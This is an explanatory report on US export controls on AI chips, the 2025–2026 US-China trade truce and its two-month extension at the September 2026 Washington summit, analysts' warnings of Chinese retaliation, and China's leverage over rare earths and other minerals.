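# Warnings of Chinese retaliation against new US chip restrictions after the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit

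## What did the United States and China agree on trade and chips before and at the Washington summit?

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced artificial-intelligence chips and the machines that make them. Since November 2026 it has also restricted remote use of such chips through data centres abroad. China refines most of the world's rare earths, seventeen metallic elements that manufacturers need for strong magnets, chipmaking tools and weapons, and requires licences to export them. Each government has used its controls to pressure the other. A trade truce reached in October 2025 suspended only some of these controls. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September 2026, the two sides extended the truce by two months and left the US chip restrictions unchanged. Analysts warned that new chip restrictions could provoke Chinese retaliation,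 which here means an official measure that imposes a burden in response to a US measure, not merely a protest or threat.

### What the chip restrictions cover

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of a good or technology abroad or requires the seller to get a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these rules, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the act lets the bureau control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The bureau can also change these controls through a final rule without prior notice or public comment, so Beijing can have very little warning of a new restriction.

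The bureau requires a licence to ship AI chips above certain performance levels to particular groups of countries. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until January 2026, officials presumed that they would refuse licence applications for the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, and for its rival AMD's MI325X. They then began judging each application on its merits, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

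Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to limit China's ability to produce its own advanced chips. The United States depends on its allies for these controls because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten the US equipment rules and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their own.

The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. For years, a listed company's subsidiary could go on buying if it was not itself on the list. On 29 September 2025 the bureau closed this gap with what traders call the affiliates rule, or 50% rule, which extended the controls to many companies the list does not name. If one or more listed companies own at least half of a firm, sellers must treat that firm as though it were also listed. For example, if a listed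 Chinese chipmaker held 60% of an unlisted parts supplier, sales to the supplier would need the same licences as sales to the chipmaker.

Washington's stated purpose is national security. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its press release for the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds a commercial aim, saying the government wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten US security. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Beijing rejects this account. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called the MATCH Act an "overstretching of national security", according to The Next Web. The licensing record fits neither description very well, because an administration that saw every advanced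 chip purely as a security matter, or was determined to block China whatever the consequences, would be unlikely to have opened a path for the H200.

### The truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi reached the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after both sides had spent months raising tariffs and widening export controls. Their negotiators had worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur, so Chinese statements often refer to the "Kuala Lumpur outcomes".

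At its centre was a swap of export controls. By the White House's account, as Fortune (2025) reported it, China agreed to pause sweeping controls on rare-earth magnets, and in return the United States agreed to roll back its latest expansion of curbs on Chinese companies, the affiliates rule. The other terms surrounded that exchange:

- The United States halved a 20% tariff that it had imposed over the fentanyl trade, and suspended trade investigations into Chinese logistics and shipbuilding, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). It also dropped a threatened 100% tariff and kept part of its "reciprocal" tariffs on hold for another year.
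- China agreed to suspend the retaliatory tariffs and other countermeasures it had adopted since March 2025, as Manufacturing Dive reported from the White House fact sheet. The same fact sheet listed an end to Chinese investigations of US companies and general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies*.
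- China promised to buy American soybeans, 25 million tonnes a year. Both governments paused new port fees on each other's ships.

Apart from the purchases, almost every item on the list suspends or pauses a measure until a set date rather than repealing it. The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, judged that the deal only returned the two countries to where they had stood before September 2025.

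The truce left several controls in force. It did not relax US restrictions on AI chips or chipmaking machines. Trump had said the day before the meeting that he would discuss selling China Nvidia's B30A, a more powerful chip than the H20 that Nvidia could then export, but the deal included no such sale. China suspended its October 2025 rare-earth controls but not those of April 2025, which still require exporters to get licences for certain rare earths. BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) found that China was still tightly restricting some shipments seven months into the truce, even though the White House had said they would flow freely. Many of the later American complaints about minerals concern the April controls.

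The suspensions were to run for about a year, until November 2026. After the Washington summit, both governments renewed them. The US Commerce Department filed its renewal rule on 5 November. China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology.

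On the same day, the ministry renewed its suspensions of two measures against named American organisations. In April 2025, China had barred exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to 16 US entities. It had also put 11 others on its "unreliable entity list", which shut them out of trade with China and new investment there. The suspensions replace these bans with case-by-case approval. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters who want to supply the 16 must apply to the ministry, which grants licences to those who meet its requirements. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes a similar application process for Chinese companies that want to deal with firms on the unreliable entity list.

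The last renewal, on 24 November, has a different end date. It extends the suspension of controls from 2024, when China banned, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened its checks on graphite. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the new suspension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that a separate clause of the 2024 announcement, which bans dual-use exports to American military users, never lapsed.

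| Side | Suspended measure | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Part of the tariffs on Chinese goods | 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Older tariffs on goods covered by 178 exclusions | 9 January 2027 |
| China | October 2025 controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
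| China | Unreliable-entity measures against certain US firms | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | 27 January 2027 |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026) gives the date for the tariff exclusions. The suspension of the minerals ban expires seventeen days after the main expiry, a gap that is probably unintended, since the original suspensions ended on 10 and 27 November 2026. Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America report, said the minerals renewal roughly matched the timing of the truce. Still, if everything else lapsed on 10 January, the ban would stay suspended for another seventeen days.

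As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended but not repealed. Companies in which listed firms hold a majority can buy controlled goods on the old terms through 10 January. The rule then returns automatically unless the Commerce Department acts again. The department has said it will consider the public comments on the rule in future rulemaking, which suggests that officials don't regard the rule as final.

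### What the Beijing summit left open

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, where he and Xi adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" and agreed on a modest set of trade measures. Theresa Terzer of the consultancy Sinolytics lists the measures in *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (2026): an agreement in principle to cut tariffs on some non-sensitive goods, Chinese purchases of Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of US farm products until 2028, and two new consultative bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

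US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV, in remarks carried by The Next Web, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." China was probably still interested in the issue, since its Commerce Ministry had spent the preceding days publicly attacking the MATCH Act. Around the same time, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese technology companies. Greer said it was a "sovereign decision" for China whether to let the chips in. According to Terzer, none had arrived by 19 May because Chinese buyers had paused their orders on guidance from Beijing. Beijing objects to the US restrictions but also discourages its own companies from depending on the chips Washington does allow.

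The two governments' accounts also differed on minerals. The White House announced that China would address shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's follow-up statements mentioned no such deal, and that nobody had addressed the suspended Chinese controls due to return in November.

The future of the truce was just as unclear. Terzer reads the two sides' pledges to keep their earlier promises as effectively extending it. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the official statements and found that neither government had confirmed an extension, although China said that continuing the truce would benefit both countries. NPR's reading is safer, because the suspensions kept their November end dates and negotiators had to take them up again in September. In *Unpacking President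 Trump's Visit to China* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a Chinese government that had economic troubles at home and wanted to gain time by prolonging the truce and heading off new US tariffs and export controls.

### What the Washington summit settled

On 23 September, the day before the leaders met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent, who led the American negotiating team, made the announcement after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the negotiators had been exploring "a bigger deal", according to the news site ChinaTechNews in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He did not promise one by the new deadline and said Washington might simply continue the existing arrangement.

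Bessent also complained that China was behind on its pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, although its soybean purchases were on course. American officials said rare-earth deliveries were falling short. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports both complaints and concludes that the extension left the central questions of tariffs, purchases, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions to the next round of talks.

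Kok and Lim (2026) say in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win* that Beijing reportedly sought an extension to the end of Trump's term in 2029. Hoo Tiang Boon, who studies US–China relations at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told them he was sure the Chinese would be disappointed with two months. But when China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the new date on 28 September, it said the extension offered companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

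Both governments published lists of what the summit had achieved. China's version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes, the Board of Trade, reciprocal tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods, the wartime alliance against Japan and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. It does not mention semiconductors or rare earths. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' summary of the fact sheet, *US China trade deal* (2026), adds a Chinese commitment to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, and explains that the tariff relief applies to $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. These goods include fish, logs and cosmetics from the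 United States, and toys and children's car seats from China. CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026) called the tariff cuts the clearest breakthrough of the visit, which suggests that its results were modest.

The two sides discussed AI as a matter of safety rather than trade. They set up an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xi said the two countries had to keep AI "always under human control", but Trump wrote that he wanted no new guardrails and that China agreed with him. The published outcomes do not connect this dialogue to the chips that run advanced AI.

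Kok and Lim report that the US side neither raised the prospect of easing the chip restrictions nor announced new ones. The analysts they interviewed counted the lack of new restrictions as a gain for Beijing, given the pressure from Congress for a harder line.

### Why a short extension raised the stakes

The published terms of the truce include no American promise not to impose new chip restrictions. Washington had suspended one rule, the affiliates rule, and remained free to write others. It had also restricted Chinese technology after an earlier friendly summit. Hoo pointed out that in July 2026, two months after the Beijing meeting, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds.

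The two-month term gave China an easier way to retaliate against a new US chip rule, because it could simply let the suspensions lapse on 10 January. The October 2025 rare-earth controls would then return automatically, and Chinese officials could say that they had broken no commitment. Had China won an extension to 2029, it could still have retaliated, but only by openly breaking a commitment still in force. The two leaders were also due to meet in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Miami in December, both within the roughly fifteen weeks between the Washington summit and the expiry. Any new US measure in that period would therefore come shortly before a meeting or the decision on renewal.

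The deadline also put pressure on China. If the truce ended, the affiliates rule and the suspended tariffs would return along with the Chinese controls. Beijing, which had asked for three years of calm, therefore had good reason to renew the truce. It was uncertain how Beijing would weigh a new chip rule against that interest. In May, Terzer had named the MATCH Act as a possible trigger for renewed escalation and cautioned that the truce might not survive if Washington pressed ahead with unilateral measures.

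## Who warned of Chinese retaliation in September 2026, and what did they say?

Warnings that name both a US chip rule as the trigger and a Chinese measure as the response are hard to find in what named analysts published around the Washington summit in September 2026. Analysts mostly discussed three topics separately: the exchange at the centre of the truce, China's control of rare earths, and the chip restrictions that Beijing wanted Washington to ease. In May and July, they had linked new US technology measures to a Chinese response more directly, though they rarely said what the response would be.

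### Comment before and after the summit

Sourabh Gupta (2026) reviewed the state of US-China relations in *Xi-Trump September Summit*, written for the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank. Five days later, in *Xi Comes to Washington*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised Trump on what to seek and what to refuse.

The day after the summit, Kok and Lim published the reactions of three academics, two in Singapore and one in Beijing. David Sacks, an Asia specialist (not the investor of the same name who has advised Trump on AI), wrote *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) for the Council on Foreign Relations. At the end of the month, Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues assessed the summit's results in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (2026) for CEIAS, a Central European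 institute that studies Asia.

| Speaker | Date | US step discussed | Chinese measure discussed | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourabh Gupta, ICAS | 4 September | Import bans and other small technology restrictions | Drone export controls and other limited countermeasures | Small US steps would not upset the truce |
| Andrew Harding, Heritage Foundation | 9 September | Keeping the chip restrictions | None named | No estimate |
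| Hoo Tiang Boon, Nanyang Technological University, to Kok and Lim | 25 September | Further tariffs and arms sales to Taiwan | None named | Both US steps remain possible |
| Huang Chin-Hao, National University of Singapore, to Kok and Lim | 25 September | Lower trade barriers or a more permanent truce | Better access to rare earths, as a concession | No estimate |
| Jia Qingguo, Peking University, to Kok and Lim | 25 September | None named | None named | Expects gradual stabilisation |
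| David Sacks, Council on Foreign Relations | 27 September | Easing the chip restrictions | Low rare-earth exports | Unsure whether exports will recover |
| Björn Jerdén, Swedish National China Centre | 30 September | Tariffs and technology restrictions | None named | The extension averted a return to the tariff war |
| Shannon Tiezzi, *The Diplomat* | 30 September | What follows the truce in January | Slow rare-earth deliveries | Outcome uncertain |

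None of these statements ties a new chip rule to a specific Chinese response. Gupta comes closest. He describes the truce as a stay on major export controls and extra tariffs in exchange for normal flows of critical minerals, and he puts its renewal first among the things Xi needed from the visit. A major new US export control would therefore undo the American half of the bargain, though Gupta doesn't say so. He concludes that the relationship was stable at the top and that a "drip-feed" of minor US measures would not change its course in the short term.

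He had a good deal of evidence for this. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, had moved against Chinese drones, internet routers, power inverters and robots over the previous nine months. Gupta thought the administration had used the FCC rather than the Commerce Department's export controls because it wanted to avoid provoking Beijing. China had taken limited measures of its own in early August, including tighter export controls on drone parts and a security review of products from Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. He attributed China's trade measures to other American actions, such as an updated Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Both governments had learned to act against each other without breaking the truce. But he was writing before anyone knew how short the truce's extension would be, and he expected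 it to run for probably another year.

Harding worried instead that Trump would concede too much to keep relations calm. He urged the president to reject any agreement that weakened existing controls on chips or chipmaking machines, and to ensure that new trade bodies left Washington free to impose more controls. He noted that Congress was considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips to China and close smuggling loopholes. He argued that a stable relationship would serve Beijing better than Washington if it held back American responses while Chinese pressure continued. His argument implies that Washington should resist the threat of retaliation, however likely retaliation is.

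After the summit, Sacks and Tiezzi both discussed rare earths and described how the truce could fail because China delivered too little, even without a new US chip restriction to retaliate against. Sacks observed that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States remained below historical levels, and he called their recovery a major question for the coming months. Tiezzi saw growing American discontent that China was not fully keeping its promises.

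The academics who spoke to Kok and Lim were even calmer. Jia said China did not expect drastic changes and wanted to steady the relationship first. Huang thought Washington would want better access to rare earths before it lowered barriers in particular sectors. Hoo came closest to the subject of chips when he said that, for Beijing, stability means knowing what to expect from Trump so that it can limit the damage. A surprise chip rule would make that harder, but the future American steps he mentioned were tariffs and Taiwan arms sales.

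Other September coverage was more general. The summary of CNA's *Warm words, limited deals* (2026) cites unnamed "analysts" as saying that lasting stability would depend on managing unresolved differences, which is too vague to count as a warning of retaliation. The introduction to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a written discussion among China specialists, includes technology competition among the questions the leaders left open. The contents of CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) show how much attention minerals were getting. CSIS released a video on China's use of rare-earth "chokepoints" on 11 September, and three days later its China specialists Scott Kennedy and Ilaria Mazzocco discussed rare-earth controls and AI safeguards as possible summit topics.

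### Clearer warnings from earlier in the year

In May, several observers had been more specific about what would trigger retaliation. Like Terzer, The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* pointed to the MATCH Act. China apparently meant to use the summit to put the consequences of passing the bill on record and to leave "the shape of retaliation" for later, though this is a journalist's inference. The article names no specific Chinese measure.

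The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) that Chinese officials would tolerate the existing US controls as long as Washington did not "dramatically escalate them overnight". This is probably the most useful of the warnings, because it distinguishes the restrictions Beijing has come to accept from a sudden expansion. It does not specify how large an expansion would have to be to prompt retaliation.

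In *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?*, a July article for the South China Morning Post, Carol Yang (2026) reported on a new round of US pressure. According to the article's summary, unnamed analysts thought fresh technology curbs and tariffs risked souring the September meeting, which would not have been retaliation. The meeting did not sour, and Trump gave Xi a lavish welcome. The episode fits Gupta's view that Beijing can absorb small restrictions when its leaders want a summit to succeed.

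### Tariffs and Taiwan as separate triggers

The most confident prediction of retaliation concerned tariffs. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *As the Trump-Xi summit draws closer, trade uncertainty still looms large* before the May meeting. The paper predicts that raising Section 301 tariffs from 25% to 50% would "almost certainly" lead Beijing to escalate, and that rare-earth controls could again be its preferred weapon. (Section 301 is a US law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices.) The warning is unusual in including a trigger, a measure and a probability, but it does not cover how China would respond to a chip rule.

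By September the danger from tariffs had receded. Gupta reported that the two governments had agreed on a 20% ceiling for the tariffs that would replace those the US Supreme Court had struck down. A 12.5% tariff over forced labour and a proposed 7.5% tariff over industrial overcapacity would together reach that ceiling. Beijing disliked the stated reasons for them but accepted the rate. Gupta did not mention a comparable ceiling for export controls.

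Approval of a US arms sale to Taiwan is a third possible trigger, separate from chips. Trump had held back a package worth about $14 billion, which he called a negotiating chip. Sacks wrote that Beijing aimed to delay the sale indefinitely, and Jerdén thought Xi might take the delay as evidence of Chinese leverage. If Washington approved the sale and issued a chip rule within a few weeks of each other, it would be hard to tell which had prompted a later Chinese measure, and so hard to judge the warnings.

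### The reasoning behind the warnings

The case for expecting retaliation over chips starts with the central trade in the truce, in which the affiliates rule was exchanged for China's October 2025 rare-earth controls. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the Busan deal in those terms, and Brookings' *Five things to watch as Trump goes to Beijing* also includes farm purchases and tariff relief in the exchange. Hutong Research, a Beijing consultancy, identified the trade before Trump and Xi approved it, in a note that gCaptain quoted in October 2025. Its analysts did not say what information they had, but the terms the White House later announced matched their description.

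The next step in the argument is that Beijing would see a new US control as breaking the bargain. This step is the weakest, because on a narrow reading of the published terms, Washington only has to keep the affiliates rule suspended. Gupta's phrase, a stay on "major export controls", implies a broader obligation that a large new chip rule would breach even if the affiliates rule stayed suspended.

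Events in autumn 2025 give some support to the broader reading. American and Chinese negotiators reached an understanding in Madrid in mid-September. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, which brought more than 3,000 subsidiaries under restrictions, according to Brookings' *What awaits the next Trump-Xi meeting*. China announced its rare-earth controls ten days after that. In the German Marshall Fund's view, Beijing then used its hold over minerals to force a return to the Madrid understanding. So China had already responded to one export control issued soon after a diplomatic agreement, and Washington had then suspended that control.

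The precedent is ambiguous because Washington also imposed steep port fees on Chinese ships in the same weeks. Brookings treats the rare-earth controls as a response to both the fees and the affiliates rule, while the Atlantic Council describes them as retaliation against tariffs. Brookings' account fits the eventual settlement better, because Washington suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for relief from the controls. If Brookings is right, the October episode is stronger evidence of how China responds to export controls than of how it responds to tariffs. But the affiliates rule reached thousands of companies at once, and China might not react the same way to a narrower chip rule.

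China has both the means to retaliate and a reason to think they work. *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, concluded that the October controls had shown China's willingness to use rare earths as leverage. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* recalled that an earlier cut-off had almost halted American and European car production. The German Marshall Fund expected Chinese leaders to conclude from Busan that "escalating to de-escalate" had succeeded, and to restrict rare earths again if necessary.

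China also kept preparing during the truce. Joe Mazur, an analyst at Trivium China, told ThePrint in spring 2026 that Beijing hoped for a longer and broader truce but was acting on the maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war. It had enacted several measures it could use to retaliate. One commentator, writing to Domino Theory after Busan, described the result as "mutual deterrence", in which Washington could use chips as a weapon and China could use rare earths.

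The warnings are harder to test because fear of Chinese retaliation may have kept the US from imposing its largest restrictions. In May the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, observed in a working-group paper that Trump had held back new export controls that would annoy Xi (NCAFP, 2026). The measures that did go ahead were mostly the small ones that Gupta counted, so China's limited countermeasures in August are poor evidence of how it would respond to a major chip rule.

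### Has Beijing lost interest in relief from chip controls?

The main objection to the warnings is that Beijing may no longer mind the chip restrictions very much. Trivium China argued after the May summit that easing them was no longer a top priority. China wants technological self-reliance, and the controls help by forcing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, even inferior ones. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the silence on chips in Beijing partly to a "reduced urgency" to win relief. By this argument, Beijing has little reason to risk the truce over another restriction.

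China's handling of the Nvidia H200 supports this view. In May, ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* described China as building its own chip capacity while refusing even the Nvidia exports that Washington had approved. Alina Maria Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200 in mid-September, although Washington had cleared roughly ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Two weeks before Stan, Gupta had listed purchases of "meaningful volumes" by ByteDance and Tencent among the achievements since the May summit. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the companies had bought chips that customs then held up.

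Other analysts doubt that Beijing has lost interest. Jerdén listed easing US technology restrictions as one of the four goals Xi took to Washington, and found that Xi had made no clear progress on it. Sacks also wrote that Beijing wanted Washington to loosen its controls on the most sophisticated semiconductors, which developers need to train advanced AI models. China may want looser controls in general, which would give it choices and remove a grievance, while still keeping particular American chips out so that they don't take customers from Chinese manufacturers.

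Even if Trivium China is right about priorities, its argument applies better to some restrictions than to others. If Chinese customs officers are already turning away finished chips, a further limit on their sale would do Beijing little harm, and retaliating to regain access would make no sense. But China needs chipmaking machines to build the domestic industry that is supposed to replace Nvidia. In May, Beijing attacked the MATCH Act but discouraged H200 orders, which suggests that it objects most to restrictions that would slow its own chip production. A restriction on renting computing power abroad might also hurt more than a ban on chip sales, since Chinese companies rely on rented computing while domestic supply is short.

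China's pursuit of self-reliance changes its reasons for retaliating against measures like these more than it makes retaliation less likely. Beijing would retaliate to deter the next restriction and protect the time its companies need to catch up, rather than to regain access to American chips. Trivium China's position allows for this, since it says that China tolerates existing controls but would stop doing so if they escalated dramatically.

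The wish for time also gives China a reason to hold back, because an open break would bring back the suspended US measures while its chip industry is still trying to catch up. The self-reliance drive therefore most likely raises the threshold for a response and favours delay over an immediate reply. By late November, The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) described a similar posture, with Beijing waiting to see how Washington enforced its new chip rules and keeping its options for retaliation open.

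## What damage could China do by withholding minerals?

China could stop some foreign factories within weeks by withholding rare earths. It would not have to announce a ban, because the licensing controls of April 2025 remain in force and officials could approve applications more slowly. China has the most leverage over strong magnets and the heavy rare earths that improve them. Its leverage over gallium is less secure than its share of output suggests, and its leverage over antimony is weaker still.

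### How an export licence works

A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral must apply to the Commerce Ministry and disclose who will use it and for what. For most of 2025, it had to do this for every shipment. The stated processing time is up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, according to CMGM, an industry website. The US Geological Survey's *Tellurium* (2026) describes similar rules for that metal, which is also controlled. A licence typically took 45 days, and exporters needed a new one if the recipient or use changed.

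Delay alone can cut supply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a motor factory has four weeks' worth of magnets in stock and its next delivery waits nine weeks for a licence. The factory stands idle for five weeks, even though China has refused nothing. Something similar happened in spring 2025. At talks in Switzerland in May, American and Chinese officials agreed to restore US access to rare earths. China never formally abandoned the deal, but it then took so long over licences that US manufacturers began shutting down production, according to CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025). An outsider would find it hard to tell a deliberate slowdown from a backlog, so China could do real damage without taking any official measure that Washington could call retaliation.

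The end-user requirement makes delays more damaging because it discourages stockpiling. Every gallium export had to have a committed end user, which made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). American consumers held 3,400 kg of gallium at the end of 2025 and used about 19,000 kg a year (Schnebele, *Gallium*, 2026), so they had roughly nine weeks' supply, about as long as a single licence application can take.

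China began easing the procedure in December 2025 with general licences, which let an exporter ship repeatedly to a named customer for a year. Three magnet makers, JL Mag, Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan, received the first ones on 2 December, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. JL Mag's licences covered almost all its customers, according to DatamarNews' *China issues first batch of new licenses for rare earth exports*. China's Commerce Ministry, MOFCOM (2025), confirmed on 18 December that it had approved some applications.

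General licences remove the wait for each shipment, but officials still choose which customers qualify and can reconsider every year. The first batch was due to expire at the start of December 2026, about two weeks after the new US chip rule. Defence suppliers can probably expect less from the system. Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said in December 2025 that officials promptly approved all compliant applications for civilian use (Caixin Global, 2025), but he gave no such assurance about military use.

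### What the April and October 2025 rules cover

The April controls apply to samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. According to the law firm Pillsbury, exporters need a licence for the metals, their alloys, oxides and other compounds, permanent magnet materials that contain them, and sputtering targets. (Chipmaking machines knock atoms off a sputtering target to coat a silicon wafer.) China imposed these controls on 4 April 2025 in response to US tariffs, and exporters still needed licences on 1 December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

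In October China tried to control goods that foreign companies make in other countries. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require a Chinese licence to ship certain magnets, sputtering targets and components between two foreign countries in either of these cases:

- Chinese rare earths from a specified list account for at least 0.1% of the product's value.
- The manufacturer used Chinese technology for mining, smelting, recycling or magnet making. No minimum value applies here.

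CSIS notes that this was China's first use of the foreign direct product rule, which Washington has long applied to chips. Washington's version controls foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

An example with invented figures shows how the 0.1% threshold works. A Japanese company makes a motor that moves wafers inside a chipmaking machine. The motor sells for $2,000, and its magnets contain $3 worth of Chinese dysprosium and terbium.

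| Item shipped from Japan to the Netherlands | Price | Listed Chinese rare earths | Share of value | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | $2,000 | $3.00 | 0.15% | Yes |
| Motor redesigned to use less dysprosium | $2,000 | $1.50 | 0.075% | No |
| Module containing ten of the original motors | $100,000 | $30.00 | 0.03% | No |

The threshold for the motor is $2. The magnets would also contain neodymium, but its value doesn't count because the ministry left neodymium off the list of inputs. The module falls below the threshold because its other parts reduce the rare earths' share of its value, assuming nobody used Chinese technology to make the magnets. The rule would therefore affect trade in components more than trade in expensive finished machines. A Dutch company that assembled the module itself would still need Chinese permission to import the motors.

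Foreign exporters would apply through the ministry's website, and the Chinese text of their documents would be the definitive version. Each seller would also have to give the next buyer a declaration of what percentage of the product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths.

The ministry said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, organisations on its control lists, and subsidiaries in which those organisations held at least half the shares. The rule on subsidiaries closely resembles the US affiliates rule. The ministry also said it would review applications case by case if they related to advanced chips, the machines and materials that make them, or AI research with potential military uses. The chips covered are logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with at least 256 layers. CSIS expected applicants to have to supply detailed technical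 specifications and thought the review would give officials wide discretion to delay licences, refuse them or attach conditions.

Other notices issued the same day added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), rare-earth processing equipment, battery materials, artificial graphite for battery electrodes and superhard materials, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. China also barred its citizens from helping with rare-earth projects abroad without permission.

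China was due to begin licensing foreign-made goods on 1 December 2025, but the truce suspended the plan before then. The licensing has never taken effect, so China's ability to enforce it abroad is untested. Companies that rely on Chinese materials would probably comply, since the ministry could refuse their suppliers' next applications. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print patterns on advanced chips, was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

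### China's share of each mineral

The best recent production figures come from the US Geological Survey (USGS) summaries of February 2026, including *Rare Earths* (Johnston 2026), *Antimony* (Klochko 2026), *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart 2026) and Schnebele's summary on gallium. *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives 2024 figures for the later stages of rare-earth production.

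| Material and stage | China's share of world output | Year |
|---|---|---|
| All rare earths, mining | 69% | 2025 |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% | 2024 |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91% | 2024 |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 |
| Gallium, primary production | 99% | 2025 |
| Germanium | About 60% (not an official figure) | About 2024 |
| Antimony, mining | 36% | 2025 |
| Natural graphite, mining | 82% | 2025 |

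China's shares for all rare earths (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes) and antimony (40,000 of about 110,000 tonnes) are calculated from USGS data. The germanium figure comes from a trade press article, *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. The USGS summary *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists China as the leading producer but gives no share, because most companies do not publish their output.

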